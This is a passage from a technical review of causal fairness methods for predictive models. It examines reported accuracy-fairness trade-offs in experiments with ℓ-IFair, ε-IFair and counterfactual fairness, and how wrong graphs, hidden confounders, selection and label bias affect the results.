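Chikahara also ran tests with three admissible variables. In the linear data, the RMSE rose by 0.218, 0.028 and 0.071 for graphs of 15, 30 and 45 variables, compared with 0.120, 0.177 and 0.115 without admissible variables. In theory, admitting a variable usually reduces the loss of accuracy, but these figures aren't a test of that because the two experiments used different random datasets.

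### When the non-descendants are enough

Li and colleagues, who developed ℓ-IFair, ran a similar simulation with 1,000 records per dataset. They drew random graphs with 10 to 40 variables and twice as many arrows, then picked the sensitive attribute and the outcome at random. They measured unfairness as the root mean squared difference between the predictions under the two interventions. The table gives the RMSE for the lower of their two noise levels, again with unfairness in brackets.

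| Variables | Unconstrained | ℓ-IFair | Non-descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.576 (0.195) | 0.623 (0.119) | 0.757 (0) |
| 20 | 0.494 (0.095) | 0.561 (0.049) | 0.579 (0) |
| 30 | 0.542 (0.063) | 0.597 (0.037) | 0.571 (0) |
| 40 | 0.538 (0.067) | 0.606 (0.036) | 0.578 (0) |

The non-descendant predictor was both more accurate than ℓ-IFair and exactly fair in three of the eight settings: 30 and 40 variables at the lower noise level, and 30 variables at the higher one. A randomly chosen attribute in a large, sparse graph often has little influence on what matters for the outcome, so dropping its descendants reduces accuracy only slightly. The comparison somewhat favors the non-descendant predictor, which used the true graph while ℓ-IFair used an estimated one. But it shows that keeping the descendants isn't always worthwhile when they are known.

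Li and colleagues state that ℓ-IFair outperformed the other fair methods in all scenarios on both measures. But with 30 variables and low noise, they report a lower RMSE for ε-IFair (0.589) than for ℓ-IFair (0.597). The differences are small throughout, usually 0.02 or less, while the standard deviations are around 0.2, mostly because each dataset comes from a different random graph. Judging such small differences would require comparing the methods graph by graph.

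For yes-or-no outcomes, ℓ-IFair lost almost no accuracy. Its AUC was at most 0.007 below the unconstrained predictor's, while the non-descendant predictor's was 0.024 to 0.084 below. However, ℓ-IFair removed only 23% to 61% of the unfairness. With 20 variables, for example, it reduced unfairness from 0.126 to 0.080 and lost 0.003 of AUC. If the loss grew with the square of the unfairness removed, as in the running example, removing all of the unfairness would have lowered AUC by about 0.02. This is a rough guess, since AUC need not follow that rule, but it is still far less than the 0.084 lost by dropping the descendants.

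### Constrained models with lower error

Li and colleagues also tested ℓ-IFair on Adult, OULAD and COMPAS, the dataset of defendants in Florida. The sensitive attributes were sex, disability and race, respectively. The table gives the RMSE and unfairness as before. "Fair" is the predictor that uses only variables that are definite non-descendants of the sensitive attribute in the estimated graph.

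| Predictor | COMPAS | Adult | OULAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.256 (0.273) | 0.433 (0.506) | 0.502 (0.088) |
| Fair | 0.263 (0.238) | 0.611 (0.187) | 0.503 (0.029) |
| ε-IFair | 0.235 (0.190) | 0.413 (0.155) | 0.499 (0.027) |
| ℓ-IFair | 0.219 (0.179) | 0.375 (0.171) | 0.491 (0.024) |

Both constrained methods had lower errors than the unconstrained predictor in all three datasets. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that ℓ-IFair is both more accurate and fairer. But the best unconstrained predictor can't have a higher error than a constrained one that uses the same variables, so the unconstrained model in these tests must have been well short of the best.

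Overfitting is one possible reason. A model trained on few records picks up chance patterns, and a penalty can help by restraining the model. Li and colleagues divided each dataset into 100 random batches of about 62 records for COMPAS, 488 for Adult and 326 for OULAD. If they used 80% of each batch for training, as in their simulations, each COMPAS model learned from about 49 people.

In an ordinary linear regression with k coefficients and n training records, overfitting multiplies the expected squared error by roughly 1 + k/(n − k). For the numbers of attributes in these datasets, this would raise the RMSE by about 11% in COMPAS and about 2% in both Adult and OULAD. The unconstrained predictor's RMSE was 17% higher than ℓ-IFair's in COMPAS, 15% higher in Adult and 2% higher in OULAD. Overfitting could therefore explain the OULAD result and much of the COMPAS result, but not the Adult result,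 unless the models were much more flexible than a linear regression.

Poor training is a more likely explanation for the result on Adult. About 24% of the people in this dataset earn more than $50,000. If the outcome is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else, predicting 0.24 for everyone gives an RMSE of about 0.43. The unconstrained model could use all the attributes and did no better. Yet Chikahara's unconstrained predictor had an AUC of 0.874 on the same dataset, so the attributes contain a lot of information about income.

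The Fair predictor's RMSE of 0.611 is even stranger, because predicting 0.5 for everyone would give an RMSE of 0.5. A predictor that uses a few variables should not do worse than one that uses none, so this figure greatly exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by dropping descendants. For OULAD, all four errors are within 0.01 of 0.5, so if the outcome there is also 0 or 1, none of the methods did much better than predicting 0.5 for everyone.

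Training ℓ-IFair with a penalty weight of zero would distinguish these explanations. If its error rose to 0.433, the penalty would be preventing overfitting. If its error stayed at 0.375 or fell, the original unconstrained model was badly trained. In the simulations, ℓ-IFair's error rose as the penalty weight increased, so the penalty does not improve accuracy in general. Without such a test, we can't determine from the results on the three real datasets how much fairness reduces accuracy.

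### Student grades and loans

Zuo and colleagues present their results for ε-IFair as trade-off curves between accuracy and fairness. For their simulations, they drew ten random graphs at each of four sizes, with 5, 10, 20 and 30 variables and 8, 20, 40 and 60 arrows respectively, and generated 1,000 records from each graph. The predictor restricted to non-descendants had almost no unfairness but a much higher error than the unconstrained predictor. ε-IFair's curves ran between these two. For some penalty weights, ε-IFair was about as fair as the restricted predictor and about as accurate as the unconstrained one.

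This result is unsurprising given the experiment's design. The coefficients were between 0.1 and 1 in size, and the noise had a variance of 1. If the sensitive attribute equals 1 half the time and influences the outcome only directly, the smallest increase in mean squared error that exact fairness requires averages about 0.09, which raises the RMSE from 1 to less than 1.05. The corresponding increase in Chikahara's linear simulations, before rescaling, is more than a hundred times larger. Both figures follow from the coefficients the experimenters chose, so they provide little evidence about how much accuracy would be lost in a real application.

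Zuo and colleagues saw no trade-off between accuracy and fairness in one setting, which had 30 variables, three of them admissible. They point out that whether a trade-off occurs depends on the data. In theory, if A influences the outcome only through admissible attributes, the best predictor is already fair. This is more likely in a large, sparse graph, where three admissible variables may block every path from A to the outcome. But each graph's test set had only 100 records, so noise could also have hidden a small trade-off.

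The first real dataset has 395 pupils, 32 features and an average grade from three mathematics tests. The sensitive attribute is sex. In the estimated graph, sex influences only how much pupils study, how often they go out, and how much they drink on weekdays and at weekends, so all other features are non-descendants. Dropping sex and these four variables still raised the error noticeably, and ε-IFair again offered a range of compromises between accuracy and fairness.

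The fairness results for new pupils are unreliable, as Zuo and colleagues acknowledge, because the test set had only 19 girls and 20 boys. With groups this small, a perfectly fair predictor's average predictions for girls and boys would typically differ by about 0.3 standard deviations by chance. Zuo and colleagues therefore also measured unfairness on the training data, where it approached zero for the non-descendant predictor and for ε-IFair with large penalty weights. This shows the training worked, but not that either predictor would be as fair to other pupils.

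The second dataset concerns loan defaults. Every other variable in the estimated graph descends from age, the sensitive attribute, so the non-descendant predictor has no inputs. Zuo and colleagues therefore left it out of the comparison. A constrained method is most useful in cases like this. ε-IFair's curve followed the same pattern as before.

Zuo and colleagues compared only borrowers aged 23 and 30, who make up 4,539 of the 32,581 people in the dataset, and measured unfairness as the difference between the two groups' average predictions. A predictor could do well on this test and still treat 50-year-olds unfairly, or give one of the two groups much more varied predictions than the other.

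### Counterfactual and path-specific results

Experiments on other causal criteria began earlier. In the law school data, Kusner and colleagues reported an RMSE of 0.873 for the unconstrained predictor, 0.894 for the unaware one, 0.918 for their residual method, and 0.929 for the method based on a student's hidden knowledge. If the causal models were right, counterfactual fairness raised the error by 5% to 6% over the unconstrained predictor. Rosenblatt and Witter's version of the residual method had an error 0.010 lower than the original, which is more than a fifth of the increase that Kusner and colleagues measured for that method.

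Limiting the direct effect of race in COMPAS reduced the accuracy of Nabi and Shpitser's predictions from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving race out altogether reduced it more, to 64.0%. Limiting the direct effect is a weaker requirement than interventional fairness with no admissible attributes.

Zhou and colleagues tested their theory of the minimum cost in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*. They measured unfairness by the average absolute difference between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions. Their simplest simulation has

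X = A + U,

Y = X + U + noise,

where U and the noise are standard normal. Switching A raises the expected outcome by 1, so for equal groups the minimum cost is 0.25, as in the running example.

In the second simulation, X³ replaces X in the equation for Y. Switching A from 0 to 1 raises the expected outcome by (U + 1)³ − U³ = 3U² + 3U + 1. The average square of this is 43, so the minimum increase in mean squared error is 10.75 when the groups are the same size. A has the same effect on the feature in both simulations, but the minimum increase in error is 43 times as large in the second.

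Given the true counterfactuals, all three main fair methods achieved exact counterfactual fairness: averaging the actual and counterfactual predictions, predicting from U, and predicting from U together with the average of the two feature values. Averaging the predictions had the lowest error, which Zhou and colleagues take as confirmation that their method is optimal.

The method is optimal, but that does not explain the differences in the experiment. When A is independent of U, the best predictor based on U is the same as the optimal average, and all three methods would reach it with enough data. The differences must come from how well each method learns from a limited sample. Zhou and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour predictor, which averages the outcomes of the most similar people in the training data, five by default. With equal groups and plenty of data, predicting from U this way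 gives an expected squared error of about 1.5 in the first simulation. Averaging the two predictions gives about 1.35, because the average smooths out more noise. This advantage is useful, but a better-trained predictor based on U would remove it.

Because counterfactuals can't be observed in real data, Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model on the law school data and used it to simulate students whose counterfactuals they knew. When the fair methods had to estimate the counterfactuals, a version of the averaging method that also trains on estimated counterfactuals had the best trade-off between error and unfairness. The unconstrained predictor had the lowest error and was the least fair. Zhou and colleagues also mixed each fair predictor with the unconstrained one in different proportions, and their method still had the best trade-off across the whole range. Results on simulated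 Adult data were similar. The plots have no error bars, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller differences are.

Another approach requires no causal graph. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on about 1.5 million synthetic causal models. They generated each model's outcome twice, once with the sensitive attribute's influence and once without it. The network takes the ordinary data as input and learns to predict the outcome people would have had without that influence. Given a new dataset, it makes predictions directly, and the user only has to specify which attribute is sensitive.

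Robertson and colleagues report strong results for both accuracy and fairness. They measure counterfactual fairness by the absolute difference between each person's actual and counterfactual predictions. The sensitive attribute must be binary and have no causes.

The training target affects what "accuracy" means for such a network. In the running example, the fair predictor N + D − 2A has a squared error of 1 on the outcome without the influence of sex, N + U + e, while the unconstrained predictor has an error of 1.5. On the actual outcome, N + U + A + e, the two errors are swapped. A fair predictor can therefore look better or worse than the unconstrained one depending on which outcome the experimenter uses.

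### Why the figures do not line up

In most experiments, constrained predictors that kept the descendants lost less accuracy than predictors that dropped them, though they usually remained slightly unfair. The main exception is Li and colleagues' larger random graphs, where dropping the true descendants reduced accuracy only slightly. Leaving out only A never reliably removed unfairness. In Plečko and Bareinboim's tests, too, most of the lost accuracy came from the variables through which A influences the outcome.

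The experiments disagree on the size of the cost, partly because they use different measures, even for the same method and dataset. On the Adult dataset, Chikahara reports an unfairness of 0.015 for ℓ-IFair, measured as MMD for gender and race together. Li and colleagues report 0.171, measured as the root mean squared difference in predictions for sex alone. Because the measures differ, the lower figure is not evidence that ℓ-IFair was fairer in Chikahara's test.

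The measures can also disagree about whether a predictor is unfair at all. We can see this by applying them to the unconstrained predictors in the running example and in the sign-change example, where switching A reverses every prediction. MMD here uses the kernel exp(−d²/(2s²)), where d is the difference between two predictions and the *bandwidth* s sets how close they must be to count as similar.

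| Measure of unfairness | Running example | Sign-change example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average predictions | 1 | 0 |
| Squared MMD with bandwidth 1 | 0.085 | 0 |
| Squared MMD with bandwidth 10 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Root mean squared change for each person | 1 | 2 |
| Average absolute change for each person | 1 | 1.60 |

Changing only the bandwidth reduces the measured unfairness in the running example to about a ninth of its original value. In the sign-change example, the first three measures show no unfairness, while the last two show more than in the running example. Li and colleagues' measure seems to belong with the last two, since they label the two sets of predictions they plot "factual" and "counterfactual". If so, they test a stricter condition than interventional fairness.

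The measures of accuracy differ as well. RMSE depends on the units and scaling of the outcome, while AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a 0.05 rise in RMSE can't be compared with a 0.05 fall in AUC. A sound comparison would run the methods on the same data, with the same measures, and compare their accuracy at equal levels of remaining unfairness. Chikahara's tables meet the first two conditions but not the third.

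## How a wrong graph or hidden causes change the result

Methods that keep the descendants of A need more causal knowledge than methods that drop them. A company has to know which variables A influences to drop them, and it also has to know how large each influence is if it wants to keep them and offset A's influence.

### Errors in the size of an effect

In the running example, sex raises measured strength by 2. Suppose the company estimates an effect of 1.5 and uses the predictor N + D − 1.5A + 1/4. Switching A from 0 to 1 raises D by 2, but the predictor subtracts only 1.5, which leaves a gap of 0.5. The non-descendant predictor N + 1/2 has no gap, whatever effect the company estimates.

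| Estimated effect of sex on strength | Gap in mean prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| 2 (correct) | 0 | 1.25 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.56 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 |

Underestimating the effect makes the predictor more accurate because some of the influence of sex on performance remains in the prediction. A company that compared causal models by prediction error would therefore choose the wrong one. If the estimate is below 1 or above 3, the corrected predictor is less fair than the unconstrained one, which has a gap of 1.

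With several descendants, the gap is the sum of each feature's weight times the error in its estimated effect. If ten features each have a weight of 1 and the company underestimates each effect by 0.1, the gap is 1. If the errors are instead independent and random in sign, they partly cancel, and the gap is typically about 0.3.

Chance errors also shrink with more data. If we estimate the effect on strength by comparing equal numbers of men and women, the standard error is about 0.2 with 100 records and 0.06 with 1,000. Errors from a wrong graph stay the same size however much data the company collects.

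### Missed descendants

Dropping descendants fails when the company overlooks one. If it mistakes strength for a non-descendant, it will train on N and D without A. The result is the unaware predictor, whose gap of 1.45 is almost three times the gap from misjudging the effect by 0.5.

Almost every statistical test would detect an effect that large, but tests often miss small ones. For example, if sex raises scores on the written test by 0.2 standard deviations, a significance test at the 1% level would miss the effect in about 94% of samples of 100 applicants and 28% of samples of 1,000.

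In simulations by Li and colleagues, the strict predictor used only the definite non-descendants in a graph estimated from 1,000 records. It removed between 32% and 72% of the unconstrained predictor's unfairness, while a predictor that used the true non-descendants removed all of it. ℓ-IFair, which keeps the descendants, was slightly fairer than the strict predictor in all eight settings. Dropping descendants is therefore the safer choice when experts know which variables A influences, but not necessarily when an algorithm has to find them.

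### A limit on the damage

Zhou and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from wrong counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*. Their method averages a person's actual prediction with the prediction for their estimated counterfactual record. Suppose this record is never further than ε from the true one. Suppose also that the original predictor is *L-Lipschitz*, which means that moving a record by a distance d changes the prediction by at most L times d. Then

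unfairness ≤ Lε,

where unfairness is the average absolute difference between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions.

There is a matching limit on accuracy if the original predictor is the best unconstrained one. Under squared loss, the error exceeds that of the best counterfactually fair predictor by at most

Var(A) · (L²ε² + 2Lε · E|E[Y | V, A = 1] − E[Y | V, A = 0]|),

where V again stands for the background causes. Under cross-entropy loss, the limit is Lε, with L now describing the log-odds instead of the predicted probability.

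In the running example, misjudging the effect by 0.5 makes every counterfactual record wrong by 0.5, so ε is 0.5. For the unconstrained predictor N + D − A, L is √2, because N and D can both change. By the theorem, the unfairness is therefore at most 0.71 and the error increases by at most 0.48. The actual unfairness is 0.5, and the error rises by 0.31 if the company overestimates the effect and falls by 0.19 if it underestimates it.

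The theorem bounds the effect of small mistakes, but a company can't use it to check its own predictor because ε depends on counterfactuals that nobody observes. It also gives no bound when predictions jump at a cut-off, as they do in a decision tree, because no finite L then exists.

### Tests with estimated graphs

Zuo and colleagues gave ε-IFair the correct partly directed graph in most of their simulations. When they estimated the graph from the data, with 10 and 20 variables, the trade-off curves looked similar. Replacing the fitted distributions with the true equations also made little difference. This was an easy test for the linear data, because the noise was normal and the method fitted normal distributions, but the result was similar for nonlinear data. In four graphs where some arrows at A had no known direction, averaging over the possible graphs still produced a usable trade-off.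 Zuo and colleagues conclude that ε-IFair is robust to estimating the graph.

Chikahara's results are less encouraging. The table compares the unfairness of three methods on linear data with estimated graphs and with the correct partly directed graphs.

| Method | 15 variables: estimated | 15: correct | 30: estimated | 30: correct | 45: estimated | 45: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-IFair | 0.069 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
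| ℓ-IFair | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| C-IFair | 0.060 | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.013 |

Using the correct graph removed more than half of the remaining unfairness in eight of the nine comparisons. It also lowered the prediction error in eight of the nine, so part of the accuracy loss in these experiments came from not knowing the graph. These results may differ from Zuo and colleagues' partly because Chikahara made the sensitive variables' effects on the outcome much larger, so mistakes about those effects matter more.

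A constrained predictor can be less fair than an unconstrained one. In Chikahara's denser graphs with 45 variables, ε-IFair had an unfairness of 0.302, compared with 0.061 for the unconstrained predictor. Even with the correct partly directed graph, ε-IFair's unfairness was 0.108. Chikahara attributes this to undirected edges at the sensitive attributes, which ε-IFair can handle only by averaging over their possible directions. C-IFair's unfairness was 0.020 with an estimated graph.

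Li and colleagues checked directly whether ℓ-IFair found the right variables to adjust for. They report *precision*, the share of the variables it proposed that were correct, and *recall*, the share of the correct variables that it found. They then gave the method some of the true arrows as background knowledge.

| Share of true arrows revealed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.438 | 0.265 |
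| 10% | 0.438 | 0.265 |
| 30% | 0.580 | 0.329 |
| 50% | 0.742 | 0.400 |

These figures weaken the case for penalising the worst estimate, because with a recall of 0.265 the list of possible causes probably often misses the right set. Background knowledge made both ℓ-IFair and ε-IFair fairer and more accurate. But recall was only 0.4 even with half of the arrows in the causal graph known, and few companies know that many.

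ℓ-IFair also did better when the sensitive attribute had no causes. In that case, its unfairness was 44% lower than the unaware predictor's. With two causes it was only 14% lower, and with four causes 20%. Results for sex or race may therefore be too optimistic for attributes such as disability.

Chikahara also tested C-IFair with user-chosen clusters that form a cycle, which the theory doesn't allow. C-IFair still removed 59% to 70% of the unconstrained predictor's unfairness, which Chikahara takes as evidence of robustness. However, the unaware predictor was about as fair, with an unfairness of 0.071, 0.034 and 0.035 for the three graph sizes, compared with 0.072, 0.041 and 0.027 for C-IFair. C-IFair's advantage was mainly its higher accuracy on the graphs with 30 and 45 variables. The test used different random datasets from the main experiment, so we can't determine how much harm the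 bad clusters did by comparing the two.

### Measuring unfairness without the true graph

In a simulation, the experimenter can carry out the interventions and measure the true gap. With real data, someone usually has to assume a graph, and a mistake in the graph can both make a predictor unfair and hide that unfairness. For example, the predictor N + D − 1.5A + 1/4 has a true gap of 0.5, but the company will measure a gap of zero if its simulated interventions wrongly assume that sex raises strength by 1.5.

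Chikahara partly avoids this problem by using graphs from earlier studies, because the training and evaluation graphs do not necessarily share mistakes. However, the non-descendant predictor has zero unfairness by definition in those tests, because the same graphs determined which variables it could use.

Li and colleagues' tests on COMPAS, Adult and OULAD are closer to simulations. They estimated a partly directed graph from each dataset, randomly chose one fully directed graph consistent with it, and treated that graph as the truth, although another choice could have reversed some of the arrows. They then fitted linear equations to the data, used the residuals as noise, and followed the same steps as in their synthetic study. Their measurements of unfairness are therefore exact only if the chosen graph and the linear equations are correct.

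In the small COMPAS batches, where an algorithm estimated the graph from very little data, the strict predictor removed only 13% of the unconstrained predictor's unfairness. A likely reason is that the algorithm missed some descendants of the sensitive attribute.

Zuo and colleagues' comparison of actual girls and boys needs no graph, but it measures the effect of an intervention only if sex shares no hidden causes with the other variables and the sample has no selection bias. It also needs far more than 19 girls and 20 boys. They would have needed about 1,600 pupils to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.05 standard deviations.

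### Hidden common causes

ε-IFair, ℓ-IFair and C-IFair all assume that there are no hidden common causes, and this assumption remains common. For example, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) describes a tool whose standard causal model rules out hidden common causes between its groups of variables.

In the earlier example, where A is religion, suppose the groups' schooling differs by 2. Religion causes 1.5 of this difference, and region of birth, which nobody recorded, accounts for the other 0.5. The company sees a difference of 2 and subtracts 2A. The groups' average predictions then match, but intervening on religion would lower the prediction by 0.5, and collecting more records of the same variables wouldn't reveal the problem.

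Dropping the true descendants of A still works when there are hidden common causes. The proof that non-descendants are safe requires only that their equations don't include A or its descendants, which remains true. An algorithm that assumes there are no hidden causes may mistake correlation for causation and drop a harmless variable, but this error reduces accuracy, not fairness.

Hidden causes of two features are harmless in some cases. In a linear model without admissible attributes, the company can estimate the total effect of sex on each feature separately, so it doesn't matter if the features have a hidden cause in common. But it does matter if one of them is admissible, as strength was in the earlier example about growing up on a farm, F:

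D = 2A + F + noise,

L = D + F + noise,

where F and the noise terms have variance 1. With strength held fixed by intervention, sex has no effect on the lifting record L. But if nobody recorded F, a regression of L on strength and sex gives sex a coefficient of −1, because among equally strong applicants, women are more likely to have grown up on farms. A company that "corrected" the record by adding A to it would create a gap of 1 where there was none.

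### Selection

Selection causes similar errors, even for attributes such as sex that have no obvious hidden causes. For example, a company has data only on people who applied, and a bank has repayment data only on people it lent to.

Suppose again that only people with a measured strength above 1 apply to the construction company. Among applicants, the average strength is 1.53 for women and 2.29 for men, a difference of 0.76. The true effect of sex on strength is still 2. If the company subtracts 0.76A, men and women in its records will have equal average predictions, but switching an applicant's sex would change their prediction by 1.24. This is more than the unconstrained predictor's gap of 1, as well as an example of the problem with selected groups that Fawkes and colleagues warned about.

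Some conclusions hold despite selection. The commonly used Berkeley data cover only the six largest of 85 departments. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* tests whether any fair causal model in a certain class could have produced these data, and finds that one could. Allowing for selection adds models to the class, so the answer would still be yes. But this shows only that a fair process could have produced the data, and that conclusion gets weaker as the class grows.

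### Sensitivity analysis

Since data can't rule out hidden causes, a *sensitivity analysis* asks how strong they would have to be to change the result. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, apply this to predictors based on residuals. In their law school example, the sensitive attribute influences college grades and entrance test scores, and grades influence test scores. Their method has four steps:

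1. Fit this model on the assumption that the two noise terms are independent, and train a predictor on the residuals.
2. Fit a second model with the same equations but a chosen correlation between the noise terms, which represents a hidden common cause.
3. Use the second model to compute each student's counterfactual grades and scores.
4. Apply the original predictor to these and measure how much the predictions change.

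Repeating this for every correlation up to some limit gives the worst case. A user can also start from an unacceptable level of unfairness, find the smallest correlation that would produce it, and ask experts whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible. With more than two features, the method has to search for the worst combination of correlations, because some combinations are impossible. For example, three features can't have a correlation of −0.9 between every pair.

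Kilbertus and colleagues found that even with strong hidden causes, predictors designed to be counterfactually fair lost less of their fairness than predictors that used all the features or all except the sensitive attribute. This supports trying the correction even when the model may be somewhat wrong. However, their analysis assumes normal, additive noise and covers only hidden causes shared by features, not those shared by the sensitive attribute and a feature.

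*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows for hidden variables that link A to the outcome, to its mediators or to the non-descendants. Its main example is predicting prison sentences without racial unfairness when the data omit defendants' housing and family background. A parameter Γ limits how strongly these variables can be related to A, and Γ = 1 means no relation. If Γ is 2 and the groups are equally large, unstable housing could be up to a third more or less common in one group than among all defendants with the same observed background. For a given Γ, the method calculates the largest and smallest possible direct, indirect and spurious effects. It can then train a predictor to keep these effects within a limit even in the worst case.

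Such a guarantee can make predictions less accurate. Suppose the company in the running example thinks the effect of sex on strength could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, because it doesn't know how much of the observed difference comes from selection. If it wants to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the best linear predictor is N + 0.2(D − 2A) + 1/2, which gives strength a fifth of its former weight. The error is 1.89, compared with 1.25 if the company knew that the effect was 2.

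*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates the range of unfairness compatible with the data across several causal graphs and all possible hidden variables. For the COMPAS risk scores, it found a racial bias of around 25%, but only in the spurious effect. Interventional fairness does not restrict spurious effects, so this result doesn't show that the scores violate it.

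When the graph may be wrong or causes may be hidden, an audit can establish unfairness more easily than fairness. One test in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) ruled a case non-compliant if the estimated harm exceeded 0.05. Even under the strongest hidden confounding considered, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was about 0.21, so the ruling stood. To certify a predictor as fair, an auditor would need the whole range of possible effects to lie within the tolerance, and that range widens with every hidden cause the auditor allows for.

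## Whether the lost accuracy is a real loss

All the accuracy losses so far are measured against recorded outcomes, which may be biased. For example, a supervisor may rate men too highly, or the police may arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour. A fair predictor then looks less accurate partly because it doesn't reproduce the bias.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

Suppose that sex makes no difference to performance in the running example, and the supervisor simply adds a point to every man's rating. True performance is

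Y* = N + U + e,

while the company still records Y = Y* + A. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this kind of error *label bias*. They give the example of minor drug offences in the United States, for which the police often arrest white and Black offenders at different rates.

The company trains the same four predictors on the ratings. The last column of the table shows the error on true performance after we change each predictor's constant so that its average prediction is correct.

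| Predictor | Error on ratings | Error on true performance | The same, with the constant adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Unaware | 1.11 | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| Fair, using the descendant | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Non-descendant | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2 |

With its constant adjusted, the fair predictor is N + D − 2A, which equals N + U. No predictor based on A, N and D can do better, because this one leaves out only luck. The fair predictor had appeared to increase the error by 0.25, but now it reduces the error by 0.25. Dropping the strength test still adds 1 to the error.

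The company can't work out the right constant from the ratings. The supervisor could have produced the same ratings by taking a point from every woman instead of giving one to every man, but average true performance would then be a point higher. The constant doesn't matter if the company only needs to rank applicants.

In practice, the recorded difference may be partly bias and partly real. Suppose sex truly raises men's performance by t points, and the supervisor's bias accounts for the remaining 1 − t. With the constants adjusted, the unconstrained predictor's error on true performance is 1 + (1 − t)²/4 and the fair predictor's is 1 + t²/4. The fair predictor is more accurate if bias accounts for more than half of the recorded effect.

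A fairness constraint corrects less of the error when the bias takes another form. Suppose the supervisor gives women only half the credit they deserve for U, so that the ratings are N + U + e for men and N + U/2 + e for women. The unconstrained predictor's error on true performance is 1.125, while the lowest possible error is 1. The best counterfactually fair predictor, N + 3U/4, has an error of 1.063, which removes half of the excess. The best interventionally fair predictor has an error of 1.114, which removes only about a tenth, because it matches the two groups' distributions but still gives women's strength too little weight.

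### Experiments with cleaner labels

Wick and colleagues argued in *Unlocking fairness* (2019) that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is a false notion. According to *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024), they tested this by adding increasing amounts of label bias and selection bias to a dataset, then measuring accuracy on both the fair and the unfair data. The results supported their claim for label bias, but under selection bias all the fairness methods failed except one that also learned from unlabelled records. Favier and colleagues add that reweighting the training records corrected selection bias but not label bias, so the method has to suit the type of bias.

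*Is There a Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta et al., 2020) shows theoretically that the best fairness and the best accuracy can coincide in an ideal distribution that differs from the available data, according to *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023). This result helps only if the ideal distribution is the one we should be predicting.

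*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) provides the best evidence from real labels. It used records of 856 pupils that included both people's guesses about how each pupil would do at school and the actual results. Predictors were trained on the guesses, using various methods to make predictions fair by sex and parents' education. Fairer predictors were less accurate on the guesses but more accurate on the actual results. Methods that looked better on the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness tended to look worse on the actual results.

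This supports the argument, but the dataset is small, and human guesses are probably more biased than most recorded outcomes. The methods also aimed at statistical rather than causal fairness. On much larger US census datasets with only one set of labels, Defrance and colleagues found the usual loss of accuracy.

A fairness constraint can also improve decisions without making them fair. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) identifies cases where a firm with biased assessments of applicants' qualifications benefits from adopting a constraint, even though its decisions then violate the fairness criterion.

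### When the fair predictor is the most accurate one

Anthis and Veitch ask when a counterfactually fair predictor trained on biased data is also the most accurate predictor in an unbiased target population. They prove that it is under either of two conditions:

1. A and the outcome are associated only because who enters the data depends on A and the features.
2. They are associated only because who enters the data depends on A and the outcome, and the outcome is as common in the data as in the target population.

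A bank's records might meet the first condition if people choose the bank partly because of their finances and their ethnic group. Medical records might meet the second if richer people and people with a disease are both more likely to have a laboratory test.

The proof uses R, the part of a record that A does not influence. A counterfactually fair predictor can use only R, and the best one predicts the average outcome among people with the same R. In the target population, A has no further connection with the outcome, so the best predictor of any kind also predicts the average outcome for each R. The two predictors agree if R has the same relation to the outcome in both populations. Selecting people by their features leaves that relation unchanged, but selecting them by the outcome can change it.

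For example, suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. If 10% of the population is ill, 31% of people with the symptom are ill. But if half of the people in the training data are ill, 80% of those with the symptom in the data are ill. A fair predictor trained on this data would greatly overestimate the risk in the population, although it would still rank people correctly.

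Both conditions also fail if A really affects the outcome. The fair predictor then loses accuracy in the target population too, by the amount the minimum-cost theorems give.

The theorem gives no guarantee for label bias, which is the problem in the running example. The fair predictor succeeds there because the supervisor adds the same amount to every man's rating. If the supervisor instead gives women half credit for strength, the fair predictor is better than the unconstrained predictor but not the best.

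Anthis and Veitch tested all three kinds of bias on the Adult income data. They invented a sensitive attribute with no effect on income, let it change the recorded race of some people, and then introduced each kind of bias. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Kind of bias | Biased data: unconstrained | Biased data: fair | Target: unconstrained | Target: fair | Target: trained on unbiased data |
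|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | 0.828 | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.820 | 0.867 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.877 | 0.861 | 0.857 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Selection on the features | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.868 |

Under label bias, the fair predictor did much worse on the biased data and somewhat better in the target population, where it recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the bias. Under selection on the outcome, it recovered all of the lost accuracy, and under selection on the features, no accuracy had been lost. Because the experimenters made sure that the sensitive attribute had no effect on income, the results show that the theory works when its assumptions hold, but not how often the differences in real records are due to bias.

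### The case against causal fairness constraints

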